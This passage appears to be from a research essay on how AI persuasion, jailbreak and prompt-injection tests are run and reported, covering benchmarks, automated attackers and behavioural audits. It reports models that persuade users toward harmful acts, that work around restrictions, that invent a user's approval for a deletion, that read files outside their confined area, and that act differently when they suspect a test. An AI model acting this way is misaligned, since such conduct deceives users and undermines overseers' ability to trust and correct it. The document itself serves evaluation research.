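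The 91% may slightly overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's persuasive ability. A model that chooses which falsehoods to defend might choose the more believable ones, so its success rate would be based on easier claims than other models faced. Testing a version of the model without refusal training, as OpenAI did with o1-preview and o3-mini, measures ability more cleanly, but outside researchers rarely have access to such a version.

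Refusals are only part of the explanation. When Dementaviciute and colleagues left out direct refusals and empty answers, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34, which is still low. Indirect refusals probably account for some of the rest. General ability also matters, since scores in the five-point opinion test followed it closely, with a correlation of 0.90, while MakeMePay scores had no relation to it. These results complicate the link that Panfilov and colleagues drew between social-science scores and skill at attacking models, because a model can have the skill and refuse to use it.

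### Counting attempts instead of successes

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures willingness to persuade directly. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval instructs a model to persuade a simulated user of a given statement. The 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories, range from harmless facts and opinions through conspiracy theories to plainly harmful acts. The user starts out strongly opposed, with a belief between 0 and 20 out of 100. After each message from the persuader, an evaluator model judges whether it was an attempt to persuade, and the score doesn't depend on whether the user's belief changed.

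Many models were often willing to argue for things they would always refuse to help with directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, tried to persuade a user to join ISIS after the user had objected on moral grounds. Jailbreaking could make models more willing.

The argument for counting attempts is that a message that fails on one persuadee may work on a more vulnerable person, or on a few people in a million. Counting attempts also makes the persuadee's stubbornness matter much less, because the persuadee mainly supplies objections for the persuader to answer. The evaluator's judgement matters more, and Kowal and colleagues report that it agreed well with that of human annotators.

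The test can show that a safeguard has failed, but it counts a clumsy attempt as much as a brilliant one. A model that always tries to persuade and never convinces anyone would therefore score as badly as one that always succeeds. The test also measures whether a model obeys an instruction to persuade, not whether it would decide to manipulate someone for its own ends.

### Do model persuadees predict people?

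Dementaviciute and colleagues cite several trials with people from 2025 and 2026 in which models matched or outdid human persuaders, including one reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. These trials don't show whether a model that persuades simulated people will also persuade real ones. An earlier review of automated tests by Dementaviciute and colleagues found strong agreement with human judgement when the tests score arguments, but mixed agreement when they measure changes in belief or behaviour, as MakeMePay and MakeMeSay do.

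OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. For its ChangeMyView test, OpenAI collected posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, had models write replies, and asked human evaluators to rate these alongside human replies. In the first *o1 System Card*, GPT-4o's replies beat a randomly chosen human reply 78.1% of the time and the unmitigated o1-preview's did so 75.7% of the time, so people found the two models about equally persuasive. But in MakeMePay, the unmitigated o1-preview got paid more than 20 times as often as GPT-4o.

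That card has scores on all three tests for five models or model versions. The human ratings have a rank correlation of −0.1 with MakeMePay and 0.1 with MakeMeSay. Five is far too few for a firm conclusion, and writing a good argument is a different task from swindling someone. The evaluators also only rated the arguments, so nobody knows whether any of them changed their minds. Still, the human results don't support reading the 25.8% as a sign that o1-preview was much better than GPT-4o at persuading people.

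Three studies from 2026 looked at the persuadee's side and found that models are poor stand-ins for people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used online discussions in which the person who started the thread had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. They measured how well models' reactions matched with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

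where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. The models scored between 0.079 and 0.178. If half the replies had worked and a model said yes half the time, those values would mean agreeing with people 54% to 59% of the time, when a coin toss would manage 50%.

The differences were also systematic. People responded more to new content and assertive language, while models favoured replies that stuck to the topic and had neat formatting. Models also gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. A persuader that learned by persuading models could therefore pick up habits that work poorly on people, and one that appeals to fear or pity might score lower with simulated people than with real ones.

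*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared each participant with simulations of that same person. 391 people in Britain gave their views on three topics, read Reddit comments and gave their views again. Six models then simulated each participant from a description of their demographics and personality. When the models started from the participant's real opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias in one direction. But all six changed their views more often than people did, by smaller amounts, and failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. The last failure is the most serious for a persuasion test, because results from simulated participants could roughly match the average effect of an argument and still fail to distinguish a good persuader from a mediocre one.

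Better simulated persuadees may be possible. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) recorded how people's beliefs changed over a conversation and scored simulated persuadees on how closely they matched those changes. Models with an ordinary prompt to act as a person scored 64, compared with 80 for a human reference. A persuadee that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs and updates it by the rules of probability after each message scored 81. However, a persuadee whose beliefs change like a person's during a conversation might still not rank persuaders as people would.

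Model persuadees may also exaggerate the advantage of stronger models. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a large 2025 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the persuasive advantage of larger models mostly disappeared after adjusting for basics such as staying on topic. But with GPT-4.1 mini as the persuadee, models' rankings on the opinion test almost exactly matched their general ability. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since the trial used single political messages and the simulation used conversations.

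Persuasion tests can't always use human participants. It would be unethical to test how many people a model can talk into terrorism, and Kowal and colleagues recall the outcry over an undisclosed persuasion experiment on the forum that OpenAI's test draws on. A common compromise, which they note Anthropic used in a 2024 study, is to have people judge arguments that the model did not write for them personally. This is cheaper and safer, but it doesn't measure the effect of tailoring arguments to each person, which may be a large part of what makes a model persuasive.

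### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

The two games once played a part in release decisions. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, included persuasion as a risk category, and all five system cards rated it "medium". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised not to release any model rated above "medium".

In the GPT-4.5 system card of February 2025, OpenAI expressed doubts about the tests, writing that real persuasion risks also depend on how somebody personalises the content, distributes it at scale and presents it over time. The influence operations it had caught often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance. Neither game tests any of this, because each conversation starts over with the same victim.

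In April 2025, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion from the risks it covers. The framework now covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. It defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit the criteria, but didn't say which ones it failed. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules against political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

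In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing and pointed to the old framework's highest threshold, a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such a model would surely be capable of severe harm, so his objection has force. But OpenAI could not have used either game to tell that a model was getting close to that threshold, because a 79% payment rate against GPT-4o, at $11 a time, doesn't correspond to any known level of danger to people.

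Manipulation has since returned to the frameworks. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The addition built on Google DeepMind's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Under the European Union's code of practice, providers of the most capable models commit to assessing the same risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian law, therefore lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

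OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for each of those other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. Monitoring solves the problem of unrealistic persuadees, since the people being persuaded are real. But it can only find manipulation that has already started, and it gives outsiders no score for comparing models.

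## What do developers disclose about the attackers they use?

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic publishes a score for manipulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a test in which the model runs a political influence campaign on a simulated social network. A version with less safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, within the range for the higher of Anthropic's two tiers of manipulation risk. Anthropic still calls the result inconclusive because the scores are close to the test's maximum and Claude models played the people being influenced. Readers can check that reasoning because Anthropic disclosed which models played those people.

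Readers of an attack test need to know who or what the attacker was, whether it adapted to the target, what it could see and change, and how many attempts it had. They also need to know which of the product's safeguards were on and who judged the results. The Fable 5.1 card answers most of these questions for most of its tests. (Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable has more safeguards and is open to everyone.)

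In this table, "not stated" means that Anthropic's description of the test gives no answer.

| Test | Attacker | Does it adapt? | Access | Attempts | Product safeguards | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | Claude Opus 4.6, following an expert's specification | Writes each turn during the conversation | Chat | Number of turns not stated | Off; with and without the claude.ai system prompt | A rubric for each risk; grader not stated |
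| Rewind-attacker | A model without refusal training; name not stated | Yes, and it can go back and try again | The model's interface; sees when a safeguard blocks it | 400 calls | On | An automated check, plus a model that looks for cheating |
| Gray Swan benchmark | People in earlier contests | No | Planted text | Up to 15 | Misuse classifiers on, injection detectors off | Not stated |
| Shade, coding and computer use | A trained attacker from Gray Swan | Trained on earlier Claude models, then run unchanged | Planted text | 200 per scenario | Misuse classifiers on; injection detectors on or off | Not stated |
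| Browser use | Professional red-teamers | No; they developed the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 | Text on a page or in a screenshot | 10 per scenario | Injection safeguards on or off | A program |

### An older model as the user

For the long conversations, Anthropic's policy experts specify a persona, its goals and its tactics. Claude Opus 4.6 then writes the user's messages to fit that description, and the model under test answers them. A conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. The newest tests cover influence operations. They have 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, in which the user's deceptive purpose gradually becomes clear.

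Opus 4.6, the simulated user, is older than every model it was testing. Anthropic compares five models on these tests, and keeping the same simulated user means that a difference between two targets can't come from a change of attacker. The tests are more consistent within one card than from card to card. Anthropic warns that routine updates to the tests have changed the results of earlier models, and the influence-operations tests replace an older set.

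The disadvantage is that the targets keep improving while the attacker doesn't. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% of the child-safety conversations when it ran without a system prompt, so the simulated user got a bad response in 16%. Suppose the next model has twice the odds of answering a benchmark question correctly and is otherwise no safer. With the median slope that Panfilov and colleagues found, the odds of a bad response would fall by a factor of 3.3:

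$$\frac{0.16}{0.84}\times\frac{1}{3.3}\approx 0.058,$$

which corresponds to a rate of about 5%. The score would rise from 84% to 95%, and a reader would naturally credit the developer's safety work. The slope comes from other attacks and other models, so the 95% is only an illustration, but the direction of the error is clear enough.

There is little sign of this yet. Mythos 5 scored 89% and Fable 5.1 scored 84% on the same conversations, a drop within the margin of error. Opus 4.6 still finds many failures in the model when it has no system prompt. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai, however, Fable 5.1 scored 100%. An older attacker is least informative when the score is perfect, because the system prompt may have fixed the problem or Opus 4.6 may have been unable to find the remaining failures.

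In the conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 scored 60% without a system prompt and 94% with one. The simulated user in these conversations needs to be realistic more than strong, because many of the people it should represent are in distress and aren't trying to outwit anyone. A newer model wouldn't necessarily play this user better, since Zhou and colleagues found stronger models no more reliable at playing customers.

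### The rewinding attacker and the paid testers

Anthropic's rewind-attacker imitates a human red-teamer who wants help with cyberattacks. It gets 400 calls to the protected model, is told when a safeguard has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Each task has a concrete goal inside a sealed-off computer environment, such as copying data out of it, and a program checks whether the attacker reached that goal.

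This is a fairly strong set-up, but Anthropic doesn't name the attacking model, so readers can't tell whether it is roughly as capable as the target or several generations behind. Fable 5.1 came out about as robust as Fable 5. Before the comparison, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven, replaced the model that looks for cheating and fixed the number of runs at eight. It then reran all four models on the new version. Reusing the older models' scores from earlier cards would have mixed the effects of changing the test with differences between the models.

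Anthropic also paid outside companies to attack Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts. Neither got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one involved work its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, after a weaker model supplied the parts that Fable 5.1 would not. Anthropic says it expects weaker models to get comparable results on their own. That may well be true, but Anthropic doesn't describe testing this, which would be easy to do by giving the weaker model the same four tasks by itself.

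The number of successes therefore depends on the threat model. It is zero if the attacker may use only Fable 5.1, and up to four if the attacker may also use a second model, as any real attacker could. The exact number depends on what the second model could have done without help. Anthropic made the final decision about all 11 cases but, to its credit, described them in enough detail for others to disagree with its decisions.

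### The Gray Swan benchmark

Most tests in a system card are specific to one developer, but Anthropic and OpenAI both report the Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. Its attacks come from public contests like the one Dziemian and colleagues described. After removing duplicates, Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. A model's score is the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

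| Target | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

The two GPT figures come from OpenAI, and the rest come from Anthropic. OpenAI counted 1,810 attacks, so the two companies apparently used almost the same set. In Anthropic's comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest model from another developer, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

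The figures for Fable 5.1 rest on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, according to Anthropic's breakdown. With so few, the true success rate per attempt could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%. Even at the top of that range, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 2.4% of the time, so the improvement over Opus 5 is probably real. The average over all scenarios also doesn't show that Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a computer through its screen. In that setting, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tools.

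The models were not all tested under the same conditions. Fable 5.1 ran with the classifiers that block misuse, while Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public interfaces, with whatever safeguards those included. Gray Swan's contests also affect the comparison, because contestants tailor their attacks to the models in the contest, which makes those models look worse on the benchmark than models that weren't there. Anthropic now leaves the contest models out of its comparison.

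That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means nobody wrote these attacks for the models in Anthropic's chart. Anthropic calls relying on static benchmarks a common pitfall, citing Nasr and colleagues. The 1.0% is best read as a measure of resistance to existing attacks.

Franco's independent study of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from June 2026, found that adaptive search did far better than static disguises. It used 7,826 goals, four families of attack and three judges. There is no reason to expect its rates to match a score like Fable 5's 6.5%. The judges differ, a search that responds to the target is a different attacker from a list of old texts, and getting a model to pursue a harmful goal is a different task from hijacking it through something it reads. A gap between an outsider's figure and a developer's therefore doesn't show that either of them measured badly.

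### Two versions of the same attacker

Anthropic's own results contain an even clearer example, because Anthropic published scores for two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions attacked the same targets in the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

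| Target, with written reasoning | Older Shade, attempts that succeeded | Older Shade, scenarios broken | Newer Shade, attempts that succeeded | Newer Shade, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

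Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but considerably less robust against the newer one. These real products show the same reversal as the invented example of attackers X and Y. A customer who chose Opus 5 for coding because of its 2.68% would have relied on an accurate figure but been misled about what a better attacker could do.

Anthropic plans to use the newer Shade as its main coding test from now on, although the results look much worse. It also reasonably calls the threat model highly permissive, since Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact set-up and risks detection by trying 200 times. But the test was also weaker than it could have been, because Gray Swan trained the older Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the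 new ones. Training it against Fable 5.1 itself might have produced a still higher rate.

The measured effect of the safeguards also depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Anthropic's injection detectors, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, cut the newer Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts. But the number of scenarios Shade broke at least once fell only from 38 to 36. The detectors would therefore seriously hinder an attacker with one chance at one victim, but would hardly affect one who could keep trying unnoticed.

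The older measure, the share of attempts that succeed, makes Fable 5.1's weakness look tiny when the model operates a computer through its screen. Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts (0.07%), but those successes were in 2 of the 14 scenarios (14%).

The browser test is less demanding. Red-teamers developed their attacks on Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used the same attacks on newer models, ten times each in 110 simulated environments. Fable 5.1 failed in 29 of 1,100 attempts without the extra safeguards and in none with them. The zero is encouraging, but nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the red-teamers could revise their attacks after meeting the new safeguards. The designers of the twelve broken defences had relied on similar tests.

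In another card, Anthropic also lists a live bug bounty across several products among its adaptive tests. A bounty pays outsiders for attacks that work, so the attackers can adapt as they go. Its result should be reported with the number of participants and the size of the prizes, because few successful attacks may only mean that few skilled people thought the bounty worth their time.

### Which model was under attack?

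Results listed under one model can come mostly from another. When one of Fable 5.1's misuse classifiers flags a request, the product can pass it to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. In the older Shade's coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, so the 9.26% in the Fable 5.1 row almost entirely measures Opus 4.8.

In the newer Shade's test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack went through it. Dividing the overall rate by that share gives

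$$\frac{0.5687}{0.64}\approx 0.89,$$

so Opus 4.8 gave in to nearly nine attacks in ten. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and resisted them all.

The combined rate is the relevant one for customers, who get whichever model the product chooses. The zero is more informative about Fable 5.1 itself, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, so the remaining 2,826 were not a random sample. An attacker who noticed the pattern would also have a reason to set off the classifier on purpose, and Shade had not trained against a product that worked this way.

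Earlier Anthropic cards contained a simpler mistake about the target model. Gray Swan found that some Claude models had reasoned first in runs labelled "without thinking", because a default setting had changed. Anthropic corrected the results. In the corrected results, reasoning made a large difference in some cases. When operating a computer without the injection detectors, Opus 5 failed 3.57% of the time without reasoning and 0.18% with it.

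The state of the safeguards also decided the result in tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Before the model's release, SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested several versions that shared one underlying model but had different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). In one test, SecureBio asked for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. The versions with full safeguards always refused. An early version with the outer classifiers switched off rarely refused, although earlier OpenAI models had refused in that condition.

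A report that covered only the finished product would have given a perfect score without showing that the model had stopped contributing to it. The classifiers were then the product's only layer of protection, and anyone who got past them would have met little resistance. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. SecureBio also gives its timetable, which is part of an outside tester's attempt budget. It got access on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

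A disclosure can be complete and still leave readers with the wrong impression. Anthropic's summary of the Fable 5.1 card correctly calls it the company's most robust model on the Gray Swan benchmark. But the coding tables, more than 80 pages in, show that Sonnet 5 did better against both versions of Shade when the injection detectors were off. Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, found a similar problem with the June card. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that Anthropic reported a decline in resistance to prompt injection, but quietly and under a reassuring headline.

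### What OpenAI and Google add

OpenAI names GPT-Red as its prompt-injection attacker and has published a long account of how it trained the model. Anthropic discloses less about the rewind-attacker. For jailbreaks that adapt over a conversation, OpenAI reports results at several attack budgets. 鲍 writes in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the October card, that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna resisted more of these attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget tested. These results rule out the worry that the ranking might reverse if the attacker had a few more tries, at least up to the largest budget OpenAI tested.

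Google has published much of what it discloses about its attackers in research papers. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a set of adaptive attacks that runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The paper also warns that a more capable model isn't automatically more secure.

In its later experiment with a swarm of agents, Google DeepMind reports how the same target does against attackers of different ability, which the other developers' headline figures leave out. If the researchers had powered the swarm only with older Gemini models, and not with Gemini 4 Argon itself, they could have fully described the attacker's budget, its access and which safeguards were off, and readers still couldn't have known that it was too weak.

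### Audits by an investigator model

Developers also use models to look for bad behaviour that nobody has asked for, such as lying about finished work or getting around a restriction. In an automated behavioural audit, an *investigator* model receives a short description of a situation to explore. It writes the target model's instructions and the user's messages, and often invents the results of the tools the target tries to use. A judge model then scores the conversation for various kinds of misconduct. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released publicly, automates these audits.

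The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used Petri to test whether GPT-6 Astra would attack systems outside the limits of a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Models simulated every computer Astra touched. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers because it wanted to see what the model would attempt without them.

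The investigator's job here differs from that of a jailbreaker. It has to find situations that bring out the behaviour, and it has to make them convincing. The first skill matters because the behaviour may be very rare. If it occurs in a share $r$ of ordinary conversations and the investigator makes it $g$ times as frequent, then by the rule of three the number of conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once is about

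$$\frac{3}{g\,r}.$$

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 conversations, an investigator that does no better than chance needs about 30,000 conversations to be likely to find it. An investigator that makes the behaviour 100 times as frequent needs about 300. This factor, $g$, is a reasonable measure of an investigator's strength, and a clean audit means little without a rough estimate of it.

While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. In one case, the model invented a quotation in which the user approved a deletion. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit covers very long tasks and multi-agent situations only thinly, and that no feasible number of investigations could characterise the rarest behaviours well.

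Anthropic's auditing missed a loophole that two successive models used. An outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside the area it was confined to, then found that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same loophole. Anthropic rates the incident as mild.

Making the scene convincing, the investigator's second skill, seems to be getting harder. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic looked at the model's internal states for signs that it took the situation for a test and let that affect a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of the audit conversations, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic publishes little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

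Suppose the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and behaves as usual in the other 57% of conversations. Its rate of misconduct outside tests would then be $1/0.57$, or about 1.75, times the rate in the audit, which would be a tolerable error. But the model may be most suspicious in the most tempting situations, since those look the most contrived, and then the audit could miss most of the misconduct. The audit can also overstate misconduct if a model breaks a rule because it thinks the situation is only a game. According to the same Chinese report, OpenAI has noticed that its models also sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection, which makes the results harder to apply to real use.

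Which model acts as judge also matters in audits, especially when it comes from the same family as the target. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades conversations slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, the first of its models to do so since Opus 4.7. In one of the card's tests of hacking ability, the model under test also judges whether its own successes used the intended weakness. Anthropic discloses this beside the results, so readers at least know where an independent judge would be worth using.

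## How could attacker strength be standardised?

To make their results comparable, testers would need either to share an attacker or to express the strength of different attackers in a common unit. If one developer attacks its model with GPT-Red and another uses Shade, a customer with complete descriptions of both attackers still can't tell whose 5% is the better result.

### One attacker for everyone

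A *reference attacker* is one that testers hold fixed to compare different targets. AutoAttack plays this role for image classifiers. For language models, HarmBench (2024) was an early attempt. It supplied a set of harmful requests and a shared way to run and judge attacks, and compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. JailbreakBench, from the same year, added a public store of attack texts that others could replay, along with 100 goals and a leaderboard.

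The *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* from MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses a fixed set of publicly known jailbreaks. It grades a system's answers to hazardous requests with and without the jailbreaks, using the same rubric, and reports the difference as the *Resilience Gap*. All 39 models that MLCommons tested scored worse under attack. The benchmark also compares each system with a fixed reference system. However, MLCommons withholds the systems' names, so customers can't use the results to choose between them.

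Reporting only how much attacks increase a system's rate of harmful answers can be misleading. Suppose attacks raise one system's rate from 2% to 12%, and another's from 30% to 36%. The second system has the smaller increase, but its rate under attack is three times as high.

The main weakness of a fixed attacker is that developers can train their models against it, either deliberately, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, or accidentally once its attacks are public. A good score may then mean only that the model was trained on those attacks.

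Fixed attacks are still useful for checking that old problems haven't come back. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra for this purpose. A failure is informative because the developer thought it had solved the problem, while a pass only confirms that the solution still works.

A reference attacker also covers only some kinds of attack. Cisco (2026) notes that HarmBench and MLCommons' AILuminate use single messages rather than conversations. When Cisco tested models both ways, the two attack success rates differed by up to 35 percentage points in one direction (Amazon's Nova Lite) and 55 in the other (Gemini 3 Pro). A single-message reference attacker would therefore have made one of these models look more resistant than it was in conversations, and the other less resistant. Cisco sells AI security products and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but that would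 explain high rates more easily than differences in opposite directions.

### Rating attackers and targets together

Chess players don't all need to face the same opponent to get comparable ratings. The rating system estimates everyone's strength from who beat whom. A similar model for attacks is

$$\text{logit}\,P = a-d,$$

where $P$ is the attacker's chance of success, $a$ is its skill and $d$ is the target's resistance. This resembles Panfilov and colleagues' formula, but here $a$ comes from the attacks themselves instead of from an exam. It therefore reflects an attacker's training and willingness as well as its general ability.

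Only the difference between $a$ and $d$ affects the result, so somebody has to choose a zero point. Suppose a reference attacker has $a=0$ and succeeds 20% of the time against target A and 5% against target B. Then

$$d_A=-\text{logit}(0.20)=1.39,\qquad d_B=-\text{logit}(0.05)=2.94.$$

A new attacker succeeds 50% of the time against A. Since $\text{logit}(0.50)=0$, its skill must equal A's resistance, so $a=1.39$. Against B, the model predicts

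$$\text{logit}\,P=1.39-2.94=-1.56,\qquad P\approx 17\%.$$

The same calculation works with odds. The new attacker's odds against A are 1 to 1, four times the reference attacker's 1 to 4. The reference attacker's odds against B are 1 to 19, so the new attacker's should be 4 to 19, which is a 17% chance.

This would let testers replace an ageing reference attacker without starting again. They would run the old and new attackers on the same targets, place the new one on the existing scale, and retire the old one. But the estimates are rough. If each of the three measured rates comes from 100 independent goals, the 95% range for the prediction against B is about 7% to 39%. Each further replacement adds error, so a long series of replacements needs many shared targets.

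A larger panel also lets testers check whether the model fits. With $m$ attackers and $n$ targets, they estimate $m+n-1$ parameters from $mn$ success rates. Panfilov and colleagues' 22 attackers and 29 targets would give 638 rates for estimating 50 parameters, so a bad fit would be easy to see.

The model fits poorly when attackers are specialised. If it is right, the difference in resistance between two targets should be the same whichever attacker measures it. Anthropic's coding tests with two versions of Shade can be used to check this on real products. The older Shade succeeded 9.26% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Claude Opus 5, which makes Opus 5 more resistant by 1.3 logits. The newer Shade succeeded 56.87% of the time against Fable 5.1, so the model predicts 26% against Opus 5. The actual rate was 91%, which makes Opus 5 less resistant than Fable 5.1 by 2.0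 logits.

No choice of $a$ and $d$ can fit these four rates, because the newer Shade evidently found something that works especially well on Opus 5. One could extend the model to

$$\text{logit}\,P=a-d+\sum_k s_k w_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the attacker's use of tactic $k$ and $w_k$ is the target's particular weakness to it. But each tactic adds a number for every attacker and every target, and testers would need to know the tactics or infer them from a lot of data. A simpler remedy is to publish separate ratings for single messages, long conversations and planted text. Any large error that remains is useful too, since it points to a weakness that the average rating conceals.

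The ratings also depend on the attempt budget. Feng and colleagues' letter scrambler overtook a trained attacker by the 15th try, so an attacker with one try and the same attacker with 100 tries need separate ratings. An attacker that never breaks a target can't be rated on it, because the logit of zero is minus infinity. A panel therefore needs targets easy enough for its weakest attackers to break and hard enough that its strongest sometimes fail.

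### Testing the attacker on known flaws

Nobody knows how many weaknesses an attacker has missed in an ordinary target. A tester can avoid this problem by planting flaws in a model and counting how many the attacker finds.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a standard set of targets for measuring the strength of investigator models, which carry out behavioural audits. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 targets.

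The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could converse with a target and set the target's instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a judge model found the right answer among the ten. With only these basic tools, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best extra tool, which had another model write varied openings of raw text for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%.

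These rates show how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a behaviour of this kind, and that the investigator finds it with probability $h$ and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the behaviour is present is

$$\frac{1-h}{(1-h)+1}.$$

With $h=0.355$, the chance falls only from 50% to 39%, and with $h=0.58$ it falls to 30%. A developer who knew these figures would hesitate to call a model safe after one clean audit.

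The rates probably overstate what an investigator could do in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues knew the right answer and gave credit if any of ten guesses matched it. Someone auditing a new model would have to work out which of the ten, if any, was correct.

A single success rate also hides large differences between targets. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of target, which had learned its behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest type, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On these hardest targets, no tool beat the basic set-up by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse. A tester who calibrated an investigator on the easy targets would greatly overestimate its success rate on the hard ones.

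Extra tools could also make the investigator worse. When it received transcripts from Petri, the audit tool, its overall success fell to 30.9%. It identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 runs, down from 60. Investigators also often ignored a good tool, never trying plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The measured strength therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, tools and instructions, and a new version of any of them needs a new calibration.

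The main weakness of this approach is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas a natural flaw might be more diffuse. Their main results also all come from one base model. Finding planted flaws is therefore better as a minimum requirement, to rule out attackers too weak to find most of them, than as a measure of what share of natural flaws an attacker will find. Even an attacker that finds nearly all the planted flaws may still miss others.

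The method should also work for jailbreaks and prompt injections. A tester could train a target to resist most attacks but fail against one tactic, then see whether the attacker discovers it. That would directly test the attacker's range of tactics, which ordinary success rates don't do.

### Strength as a cost

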